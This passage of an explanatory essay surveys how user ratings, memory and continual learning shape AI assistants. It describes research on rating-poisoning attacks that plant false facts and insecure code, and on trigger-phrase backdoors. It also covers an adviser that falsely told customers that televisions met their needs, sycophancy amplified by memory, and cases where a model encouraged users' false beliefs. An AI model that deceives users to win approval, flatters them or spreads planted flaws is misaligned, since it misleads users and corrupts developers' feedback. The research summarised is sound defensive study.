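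Someone who rates a conversation immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the adviser can distort that guess. The simulated outcome is calculated separately, and the adviser's sales talk does not affect it, so the adviser gains nothing by raising false hopes. In one example, the adviser trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer required, when neither did. The adviser trained with hindsight said that none of the options had it.

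The researchers then tested both kinds of shopping adviser on 200 real people. Participants rated the adviser after the conversation. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone rated the adviser again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret. The benefit score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

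| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People gave nearly the same immediate ratings to an adviser that helped customers and to one, trained on immediate ratings, that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. Ratings of the helpful adviser correlated significantly with how much people benefited, but ratings of the other did not, so training on immediate approval had made that approval less informative.

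The remedy works well here because the adviser cannot change whether a television has 8K resolution. It would not help Bob, because the AI has changed him and he would still approve in hindsight. Sharma and colleagues describe real cases like this, in which about 50 users seemed to have adopted elaborate false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, and often to have acted on them. Most still held those beliefs when the conversation ended, so asking them later might have produced another thumbs-up.

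Approval is normally good evidence of what people want because their wants cause it. That reasoning fails when the AI has produced the approval by hiding a failed flight booking or changing the user's mind. A developer would then need evidence the AI was less able to influence, such as what users said they wanted beforehand, whether the flight was actually booked, or how similar people who never used the product feel. Such evidence takes more work to collect than a thumbs-up, and a user's earlier wishes are not always wiser than their later ones.

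## Can a small group of users change the model for everyone?

A small group of users may be able to change a popular assistant for everyone, because the majority can outvote them only on questions it has also rated, and most people rarely rate anything. Where many users have rated the same question, a few strange ratings should have little effect. The KTO method seems to support this, since its updates favour the majority when users disagree about two answers.

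### Two hundred ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could use ratings to teach a model something false. This seemed unlikely because other people's feedback should dilute the attacker's, users cannot write the answers they rate, and researchers had often described training on ratings as changing a model's tone rather than its knowledge.

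To get around this last obstacle, the attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes answers truthfully and sometimes falsely, then gives the false answers a thumbs-up. These ratings go into the training data with everyone else's.

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights. The researchers trained it with KTO on 2,000 rated answers: 200 poisoned ones from the simulated attacker and 1,800 from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary feedback. One of the false claims was that an animal called a "wag" exists. Before training, the model chose false statements about such inventions in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it chose them in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question the model was meant to get wrong. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

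A multiple-choice question makes the attack easier, because the model must pick one of two statements and training has just favoured one of them. Most people just ask what a wag is, and when the researchers did the same, the attack mostly failed. Even with 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000, the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but a small group would struggle to supply half of a large company's feedback.

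Insecure code was much easier to spread. The researchers rewarded programs that skip a standard security check when connecting to a website, an omission that could let a criminal intercept the data. After only 200 poisoned ratings, the model included this flaw in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code, so the ratings only had to make it do so more often. If they are right, a small group would find it easier to reinforce a model's existing flaws than to teach it that wags exist.

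The effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the figure for the invented facts was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. This looks far weaker than the KTO result, though Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

Nobody has publicly shown that the attack works on a commercial assistant. GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of trials when the researchers prompted it, so an attacker could obtain false answers to rate highly. But the researchers could not train GPT-5 on the ratings. The companies may also filter feedback in ways outsiders cannot see.

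### Does more feedback dilute the poison?

The researchers also planted false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market, and varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback. Before training on this feedback, the model chose the false headline in 34% of multiple-choice questions. A hundred poisoned ratings raised this by a statistically significant amount. When they mixed in 10,000 ordinary ratings, about a hundred for every poisoned one, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the total.

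Hillel and colleagues think a small group can change the model because the poisoned ratings all push it in the same direction, while ordinary ratings are mostly about other subjects. A million ratings of recipes, for example, would not correct a false claim about wags. If so, a small group would have more influence over obscure subjects than over those that many other people also rate.

The same pattern appeared on a larger scale in experiments on a different kind of poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents that trained the models to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on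 more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Souly and colleagues also found that an attack's success depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour.

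The figure of 250 does not apply to thumbs-up ratings. Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who could write the training examples, which a chatbot user cannot do. Their models also had little to unlearn, because ordinary text never contains the secret phrase. A user who wants to change a model's answer to a common question has to overcome everything the model has already learned about the subject.

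### The few who press the buttons

Some users have far more influence than others, even without trying to manipulate the model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for programmers over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and 98% of conversations contained no rating. One more person who rated 200 answers would have supplied half of all the ratings. Hillel and colleagues used the same number of poisoned ratings in their main experiments. At one a minute, submitting 200 ratings would take less than three and a half hours.

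Users who rate answers are unlikely to be typical. Sharma and colleagues warn that people who rate Claude's answers choose to do so, and may be more likely to when an answer is unusually good or bad. Written feedback is skewed towards complaints, partly because people often leave once they have what they want. In the conversations used in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of users' messages contained positive feedback.

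### Eighty users against twenty

Pooled ratings can also mislead a developer even when every user gives honest ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps American teenagers apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they prefer answers that mention the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather read about something else.

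Suppose there are 100 users, 20 of whom have low incomes. Reading about the grant wastes a little of the richer students' time, but it may decide whether a poorer student can afford college. The numbers for the benefit are invented:

| Users | Number | Benefit of mentioning the grant, per user | Total benefit | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 80 | −1 | −80 | Without the grant |
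| Lower income | 20 | +20 | +400 | With the grant |
| Everyone | 100 | +3.2 on average | +320 | Without the grant, by 80 to 20 |

Mentioning the grant does more good overall, but a reward model trained on these choices learns the opposite. The standard method assumes that the bigger the difference between two answers' scores, the more often people will choose the better one. It therefore works backwards from the choices to the scores:

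```
score without the grant − score with the grant = log(80 / 20) ≈ 1.39
```

This formula does not include the benefit to the poorer students, so the result would still be 1.39 if that benefit were +2,000 instead of +20.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the students' income "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's ratings but is missing from the reward model's training data. They prove that the standard method ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The rule gives too little weight to people with unusually strong preferences. This is unfair to the poorer students, but it also limits the influence of fanatics, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

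Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have a similar problem, because a furious thumbs-down counts the same as a mild one. The poorer students might make up for this by rating more often. If they were five times as likely to rate as the others, they would win by 100 ratings to 80. Trolls can also outvote other users by rating more often.

The Borda count also rewards some kinds of lying. Suppose 100 users compare three responses to a short story: a blunt critique, a kind one and no critique at all. 55 users prefer the blunt critique to the kind one, 45 prefer the kind one, and everyone prefers either critique to none. If each user compares every pair, the blunt critique wins 55 + 100 = 155 comparisons and the kind one wins 45 + 100 = 145. Now suppose 11 of the 45 pretend they would rather have no critique than a blunt one. The blunt critique drops to 144 wins, so the developer trains the model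 to be kind, even though most users prefer the blunt critique. None of the 11 users' ratings looks obviously malicious.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree, which the developer can then investigate. They tested the model on data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, with no labels showing which was which, and it detected the disagreement. When they used a score near the bottom of each answer's range, the model rated a harmful answer above a safe one in 13% of test cases, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by two percentage points. The method can alert a developer about the grant, but somebody still has to decide whether the model should follow the 20 students'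 preference.

### Telling helpers from trolls

Meta had to deal with hostile users when it released BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot, to American adults in 2022. The paper *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as an example of what such users can do. Meta planned to retrain the chatbot on its conversations in large batches instead of online, which left time to filter the data.

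The feedback was better than Tay's history might suggest. Users liked about 4% of the messages from the largest version and disliked about 3%. For a smaller version, paid workers who reviewed a sample agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. But the workers judged 31% of the users' own messages to be bad, and 42% of the bad ones to be rude or inappropriate. People who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another.

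In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used this tendency to build a filter. They divided the training data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeated this until they had predictions for every part. If a user's labels disagreed with the predictions too often, the filter removed all of that user's messages. For other users, it removed only the messages whose labels disagreed with the predictions.

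To test the filters, the researchers used labels from simulated users, half of them trolls, to train small models to recognise unsafe messages. With only helpful users, the models made errors in 4% of cases. The table shows the results for two kinds of troll.

| What the filter removed | Error rate when trolls usually gave the wrong label | Error rate when trolls sent only unsafe messages and called them safe |
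|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 12% | 28% |

The combined filter worked well against trolls who mislabeled all sorts of messages, but when trolls labeled abuse as safe, every filter in the table made the model worse than using no filter. Real trolls may also be harder for such filters to catch, because they could rate hundreds of ordinary answers honestly and only a few falsely, or spread the false ratings over many accounts.

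*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes how Meta later used BlenderBot 3's conversations, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and multiple-choice feedback to train new models meant to be more helpful and safer.

Filters also remove honest feedback. In the test with trolls who usually gave the wrong label, only 54% of the messages that the combined filter removed were the trolls' bad data. The filter checks for disagreement with a model's predictions, so it can also remove feedback from sincere users with unusual opinions. The developer decides how much disagreement to tolerate.

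*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a filter that gives the developer even more control. Users compare answers from two models, one of which the developer knows to be better, and those who prefer the better model's answers count for more in training. This should reduce the influence of careless users, but also of anyone who sincerely likes the other model's style, which might include many of the people who wanted GPT-4o back.

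Whether it is a fault to drop raters who keep giving unexpected answers depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. Dropping these raters makes sense if their role is merely to extend the developer's judgement. But if raters have authority over how the model should behave, dropping them is more like discarding votes.

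A developer can also leave the feedback unchanged and test the new model before releasing it. This works best for problems the developer has thought of. A routine security test could catch the insecure code, since the flaw is well known, but few companies would think to ask about wags. The poisoned models' scores on general knowledge stayed about the same, and the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments appeared only after the secret phrase. Testers would do better if they also compared the old and new models on the questions users had rated, particularly those that only a few accounts had asked.

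### Can a voting rule make honesty pay?

Economists call a voting rule strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that some existing ways of training a model on many people's preferences are far from strategyproof. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the trained model almost useless to the group as a whole.

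*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves a related result about training that pools anonymous ratings. In its mathematical model, a rater gains by exaggerating and gains more by exaggerating further, so no amount of exaggeration is optimal for the rater.

Completely preventing raters from gaining by misreporting their preferences could greatly reduce the model's benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues draw on a classic theorem about elections, which implies that a rule with this protection, called a strategyproof rule, must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Either could be terrible for everyone else. The researchers prove that with k raters, a strategyproof rule can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/k of the benefit of the best possible model, or 1% with 100 raters.

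Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest the median as a compromise. Suppose five users want a model's bluntness set to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Both the average and the median are 4. If the user who wants 6 claims to want 10, the average rises to 4.8, but the median stays at 4. Their method combines medians with cautious estimates of what each rater wants. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it gives raters little reason to lie and comes close to the best result as the numbers of raters and ratings grow.

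The assumptions are hard to meet because the method has to estimate each person's preferences separately. That takes many comparisons per person, and the programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* gave about one rating for every two users. The median would not help the 20 students who need the grant either, because it doesn't account for how much they need it. A rule that did would have to rely on what students reported, and richer students who disliked reading about grants could exaggerate too.

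*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, lists other defences, including different voting rules, models that represent disagreement explicitly, and feedback forms that let people say more than which answer they prefer. The developer would also choose among these.

### Asking the public

Developers can also openly invite a chosen group to influence a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried this with a constitution, a written list of principles for training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and Siddarth, 2024) describes how they chose a population to consult, collected principles from the public and trained a model on them. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on a developer's principles, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics,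 helpfulness and harmlessness.

The experiment shows that members of the public can write workable principles, but it does not solve the problem of the 20 students. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants chose would govern everyone.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's existing rules, the *Model Spec*, with public opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each one. A model then ranked the same answers according to the *Model Spec*, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with the rankings most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

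Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It says it is less likely to adopt proposals that affect its highest-ranking rules. OpenAI also chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

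This gave 1,000 people a say in how ChatGPT should treat hundreds of millions. Unlike a group of trolls, they took part in a publicly described process, and OpenAI released their answers for other researchers to study. They could only advise, though OpenAI had introduced the project by saying that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. When it revised the *Model Spec* in October 2026, OpenAI said that it writes the document and sets the boundaries within which users direct the model's work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

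## What do memory and personalisation let one user change?

Memory and personalisation let a user change a great deal about how a model responds to them, even though a single user rarely has much influence over how it responds to everyone. These changes do not depend on other users' feedback or require a new version of the model. The system changes the text it gives the model and leaves the weights alone, so someone who asks the same question from another account still gets the usual answer.

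### From a passing remark to a later answer

Suppose a writer complains to an assistant that magazines keep rejecting their comic stories, and adds that editors probably dislike humour. The assistant might save this note:

```
Writes comic short stories. Several rejections. Believes editors dislike humour.
```

Users can tell most assistants to remember something, but the model also picks out, without being asked, details that look useful for later.

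A month later, the writer opens a new chat, pastes in a story and asks if it is ready to send out. The system then chooses which stored text to give the model. It may add a short profile of the user to every chat, search old chats for passages related to the question, or both. It puts the chosen text into the context window with the system prompt, the question and the story, and the model bases its answer on all of it.

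Without the note, the answer might be that the story needs work because the middle drags, whereas with it the answer might be that the story is ready and the writer should try magazines that specialise in humour. The magazine tip is helpful, and the writer did not have to explain again what they write. But the note also includes the claim that editors are to blame for the rejections, and a model that goes along with this could overlook the slow middle.

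Deleting every copy of a user's remark would end its influence on later chats. That is far easier than getting a model to unlearn something stored in its weights.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI describes its current memory features in *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic in *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and Google in the privacy pages it updated in October 2026.

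| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can draw on | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions and, on some plans, files and connected apps such as Gmail | Notes that Claude files by topic during chats; on paid plans, also past chats | Past chats, saved instructions and, for some users, connected apps |
| What the user can see | A summary, which may leave things out, and the sources of some answers | Every saved note | A summary |
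| How to remove something | Delete the saved memory and the chat it came from | Delete the note, because deleting the chat does not remove it | Edit the summary, or delete the chat |
| Health, religion, politics and similar topics | ChatGPT may remember what the user shares | Claude saves them only if the user turns this on | Gemini may use what the user shares |
| How to keep a chat out of memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

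ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past chats since 10 April 2025, according to *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025). Memory may therefore have played a part in the GPT-4o episode two weeks later. In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing its list of separate memories with a summary that the system keeps rewriting in the background. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the company wanted to deal with stale and incorrect memories, which build up when hundreds of millions of people use a product for years.

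ChatGPT's new memory system did better on OpenAI's own tests, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. Factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8%, and accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. ChatGPT also followed users' preferences 71.3% of the time, up from 55.3%, though this figure doesn't measure whether those preferences were sound.

A summary is harder to check than a list. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details ChatGPT can still use, and that the sources under an answer may not include everything that influenced it. Users can return to the older list where that option is available. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but does not delete the chat or file it came from. To remove a remark completely, the comic writer might have to delete the saved memory, correct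 the summary, and delete the original chat and any file that repeats the remark.

The developers also limit what memory can do. Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks. It also won't save anything that breaks Anthropic's usage policy, according to the company's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Gemini won't save information that Google's systems flag as possibly breaching its terms, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. When a ChatGPT user turns memory off, OpenAI may still use some context from other chats in rare, high-risk situations.

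A remembered request can change defaults such as bluntness and warmth, but like a typed one, it should not bypass the hard rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec*.

### Choosing a personality

Users can also change those defaults from a menu. ChatGPT has several base styles, including Friendly, Professional, Candid and Quirky. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists in December 2025. A user can set each one to more, less or default. In an example from OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the warmer answer to a request for job interview preparation tips begins "You've got this."

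These settings mostly affect tone. According to OpenAI, a user who has chosen Friendly and asks for code to calculate shipping costs should get ordinary code without chatty language. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a less warm tone would not make flattery much less persuasive.

A saved memory can override the personality a user chooses in ChatGPT. For example, if ChatGPT has saved a note that the user prefers serious, professional replies, the note may weaken or cancel the Quirky personality. The user might then have to trace the problem to a remark they made months ago.

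### Agents that write their own instructions

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and running programs, often keep their notes in ordinary text files. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the user writes standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the agent writes its own notes in a separate folder. According to Anthropic, the agent's notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, facts about the project, and where to find outside information.

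At the start of each session, the system gives the model the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's index of notes, whichever is shorter. The model can open the more detailed files when it needs them. So if a programmer corrects the agent on Monday, it may behave differently on Tuesday even though no one wrote an instruction. The programmer can open, edit or delete any of these files, or turn automatic notes off.

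OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves, goes further. Its files define much of its character, and the agent may rewrite them as it works. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and OpenClaw's *Memory overview* list the main ones:

| File | Contents | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| AGENTS.md | Rules for how to work | Every session |
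| USER.md | The user's preferences, written as commands | Every session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Private sessions with the user |
| Daily notes | What happened that day | Today's and yesterday's, when a new session starts |

OpenClaw's starting template, *AGENTS.md*, tells the agent to update its rules when it learns a lesson and to record its mistakes so it does not repeat them. A background process, which OpenClaw calls dreaming, scores recent notes and moves some into long-term memory. To qualify, a note must have come up often enough and in response to varied enough searches. The process also writes a diary so the user can review what it did.

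OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* tells the agent that the personality file is "yours to evolve" and that it should inform the user of any change. But this instruction is only text that the model reads, so it does not guarantee that the user will hear about a change. OpenClaw says that a note may record that the agent needs approval before doing something, but the software does not enforce the note. A user who wants a firm limit has to use the approval settings or restrict what the agent can reach. Anthropic likewise calls its files "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends using a separate program to block actions.

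Notes can also conflict, and Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. It also warns that Claude follows long files less reliably. An agent that gains a few rules every week could therefore drift from what its user first asked for, even if each rule was sensible when written. Third parties can plant false memories in an agent, and OpenClaw keeps files it has marked as untrusted out of the model's context.

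Some of these files affect other people. Programmers usually share a project's CLAUDE.md with their team, so one person's instruction can change how the agent behaves for every colleague who works on the code. OpenClaw is supposed to keep MEMORY.md out of group chats, but the personality file still applies there, so others in the group encounter whatever character the user has given the agent.

### Advice from a model that knows the user

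Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether models give more flattering advice when they have information about the user. They had 38 American college students replace their usual chatbot with GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student had a single continuous conversation with the model and sent 90 messages on average.

The researchers then asked five models about ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each prompt ended with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority view of three human judges for 81.5% of a sample of 300.

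The models answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a student's whole conversation, and with a memory profile condensed from that conversation. The table gives changes in percentage points, estimated with a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios and between students.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the whole conversation | Change with a memory profile |
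|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from, even though it cannot have contained more information about the student. The researchers had presented the profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, and they suspect that such instructions matter more than the information itself.

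When the researchers replaced the student's conversation with unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Some models apparently become more agreeable after any long stretch of text. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference in the two models where the researchers measured it.

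Students compared a model's explanations of political policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, written with and without their conversation as context. On average, the context did not bring the explanations significantly closer to the students' views. It did so only when the model could infer those views from the conversation. When the model inferred them very accurately, the explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than when it could not infer them at all.

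The study has several weaknesses. All 38 participants were students, and the researchers had to build the memory profiles themselves because companies do not offer their own memory features to outside programs. Llama's figure for whole conversations is less reliable than the rest because the researchers dropped 38% of the conversations, which had made the model produce nonsense. The five models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The newest, GPT 5.1, did not become significantly more sycophantic, so the problem is avoidable. A different memory system might affect that model, though.

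### When a belief becomes a note

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared memory with full chat histories more directly, using artificial conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about a factual question. It tested five models with three memory systems, and the models went along with the misconception more often when they used memory than when they received the full chat history. Much of the increase came from extraction, the step in which the system turns a conversation into notes.

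Extraction may do this by dropping the context that made a belief look doubtful. The comic writer said that editors "probably" dislike humour, and the assistant may have disagreed. The note omits the "probably" and any disagreement, which a model given the whole chat would have had.

*PersistBench* (2026) gave models notes that contained clearly false or extreme opinions, then asked objective questions. Although nobody pressed the models to agree, some answers repeated the user's belief, flattered the user's self-image, or deferred to expertise the user had claimed. A model might therefore be more likely to agree with the writer's theory about editors if their profile also mentioned a job in publishing.

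Agents can add to the problem because they write notes for themselves. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) calls it "persistent sycophancy" when an agent accepts a user's claim, writes it down and relies on it in a later chat, where the original conversation is no longer visible. Its 1,600 test tasks present the same claims with different degrees of commitment. In some the user merely mentions a view, while in others the user tells the agent to follow it from then on. Earlier tests of sycophancy would have missed this effect because they examined only the model's replies.

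A remedy that simply had models remember less would also remove what people like about memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) instead tests whether a model can distinguish when a memory should guide its answer from when it should ignore, limit or update that memory. That seems the right ability to test, since the comic writer's genre is relevant when they want to know where to send a story, but their theory about editors doesn't help judge whether the middle drags.

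These experiments used artificial notes and conversations, or a simple memory system built by researchers. The results show that memory can make models more sycophantic, but not how often this happens to people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. There is even less evidence about long use. Jain and colleagues expect that more than two weeks of conversation would increase mirroring, but they did not test this.

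### A different assistant for each person

People want different things from an assistant, so no single default can suit them all. When a developer trains on pooled ratings, the 80 richer students in the college example outvote the 20 who need to hear about the Pell Grant. An assistant that remembered which students had low incomes could tell those 20 about the grant and leave it out for everyone else. For the person who wanted their pasta recipe to be vegan, a note in memory can deal with the complaint without changing anyone else's recipes.

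Personalisation also limits the spread of some kinds of damage. A troll who fills their assistant's memory with abuse mostly spoils their own assistant, at least as long as the developer does not train on that content. OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts unless the user has opted out.

Keeping each user's memory separate also removes a safeguard. When a developer pools ratings, other people's ratings can outweigh one person's mistake. Nobody else rates what goes into a user's memory, so a mistake there can last until the user or the model notices it. Users who already agree with a note have little reason to check it for mistakes. An assistant that adapts to each user's politics could also give people with different views different accounts of the same policy without their knowing it.

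Jain and colleagues reply that a model can personalise its answers without just mirroring the user. They compare it to therapy, which is valuable largely because it exposes people to views other than their own. An assistant could use the comic writer's profile to pick suitable magazines and suggest funnier lines, and still tell them that the middle of a piece drags. They accept that some mirroring may be welcome in personal advice, though less so in politics. The experiments suggest that many models do not yet separate personalisation from mirroring well.

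Memory also makes models harder to test, because testers usually run them without any user's history. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked the least sycophantic of the five models without context. Adding the estimated effect of a memory profile raises its sycophancy rate from 30% to about 75%, while GPT 5.1 stays at around 41% and becomes the least sycophantic. Someone who chose a model by its score on an ordinary test could have ended up with one of the worst for people who use memory.

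A developer cannot test a model with hundreds of millions of user histories, but it could test a varied sample, or have volunteers try the test questions in their own accounts. Jain and colleagues also suggest that a system could compare its personalised answer with the one it would have given without the user's history. If the personalised answer is much more agreeable, the system could warn the user or offer another view.

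Users can make a similar comparison themselves. Google says Gemini offers some subscribers a "Try without personalization" option, and ChatGPT users can start a temporary chat that doesn't use their memories or custom instructions. The comic writer could use either kind of chat to ask again whether the story is ready. But they would probably do so only if they suspected the original answer was too kind, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic models as objective.

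## What happens when a model keeps learning from its users?

An assistant that relies on memory needs the right note in every session. Without it, the model answers as if the earlier conversation never happened. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such an assistant to the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on clues tattooed on his body.

Continual learning is a model's ability to keep gaining lasting knowledge and skills after release without losing old ones. Ordinary retraining also produces lasting changes, but it is slow and expensive because the developer has to train the model on the old material again along with the new. Transformer compares this to having to repeat a whole driving course to learn parallel parking. Online learning, such as Cursor's five-hour cycle, makes updates more frequent, but it counts as continual learning only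 if the model keeps its earlier abilities.

### Why new lessons erase old ones

Training a model on new data can erase abilities it had before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Amplify Partners' *Announcing our investment in Engram* quotes research that attributes this to all of a model's tasks sharing the same weights.

A hypothetical model has a single weight, w. Its error on arithmetic is (w − 2)², and its error on poetry is (w − 6)². After training on arithmetic, w is 2 and the arithmetic error is 0. If the developer then trains only on poems, w moves to 6. The poetry error falls to 0, but the arithmetic error rises to 16, and the developer can't detect this from the poems. Training on both subjects together would put w at 4, with an error of 4 on each. A real model has billions of weights and can usually reach a much better compromise, but only if its training favors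 low error on both subjects.

One standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Another penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The research that Amplify Partners quotes uses a model with a large bank of memory slots and updates only the slots that a new fact activates unusually strongly, so most of the model stays unchanged.

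### Adding a lesson to a finished model

Developers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin grids of numbers to a large one:

```
output = W·x + B·(A·x)
```

Here x is the input to one part of the model and W is that part's original grid of weights, which stays frozen. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a LoRA of rank 8, A is 8 by 1,000 and B is 1,000 by 8, so training adjusts only 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Adapters tend to learn less than full retraining but also forget less.

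A model could instead update its weights while it is in use. A contributor to the online discussion *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an extreme version that keeps training the model on the text it is reading. The contributor thinks the closest method to this is E2E-TTT, which prepares the model in advance to benefit from such updates. The learning would be continual only if the system kept the changes after the conversation, but then it would be using changes that nobody had had time to test.

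Training a model on a body of text so that it can use the contents is harder than it sounds. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Jack Morris of Engram, a start-up that works on continual learning, considers a model that should know every email a person has written. Morris argues that continuing ordinary training on the emails works poorly with such narrow collections. A model might memorise an email without being able to answer questions about it, let alone use it in new work.

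Dong and colleagues, whose models wrote down lessons from puzzle games, avoid this by training on what a text does to the model's behaviour. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, gets the lessons, while the version in training, the student, does not. The student writes a response, and training lowers this loss at each word:

```
loss = KL( student without the lessons ‖ teacher with the lessons )
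```

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the student is equally likely to move left or right, but the lessons include a warning about a hole on the left, so the teacher assigns 10% to left and 90% to right. The loss is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. If training shifts the student to 20% left and 80% right, the loss falls to about 0.04, and the student mostly avoids the hole without being given the warning.

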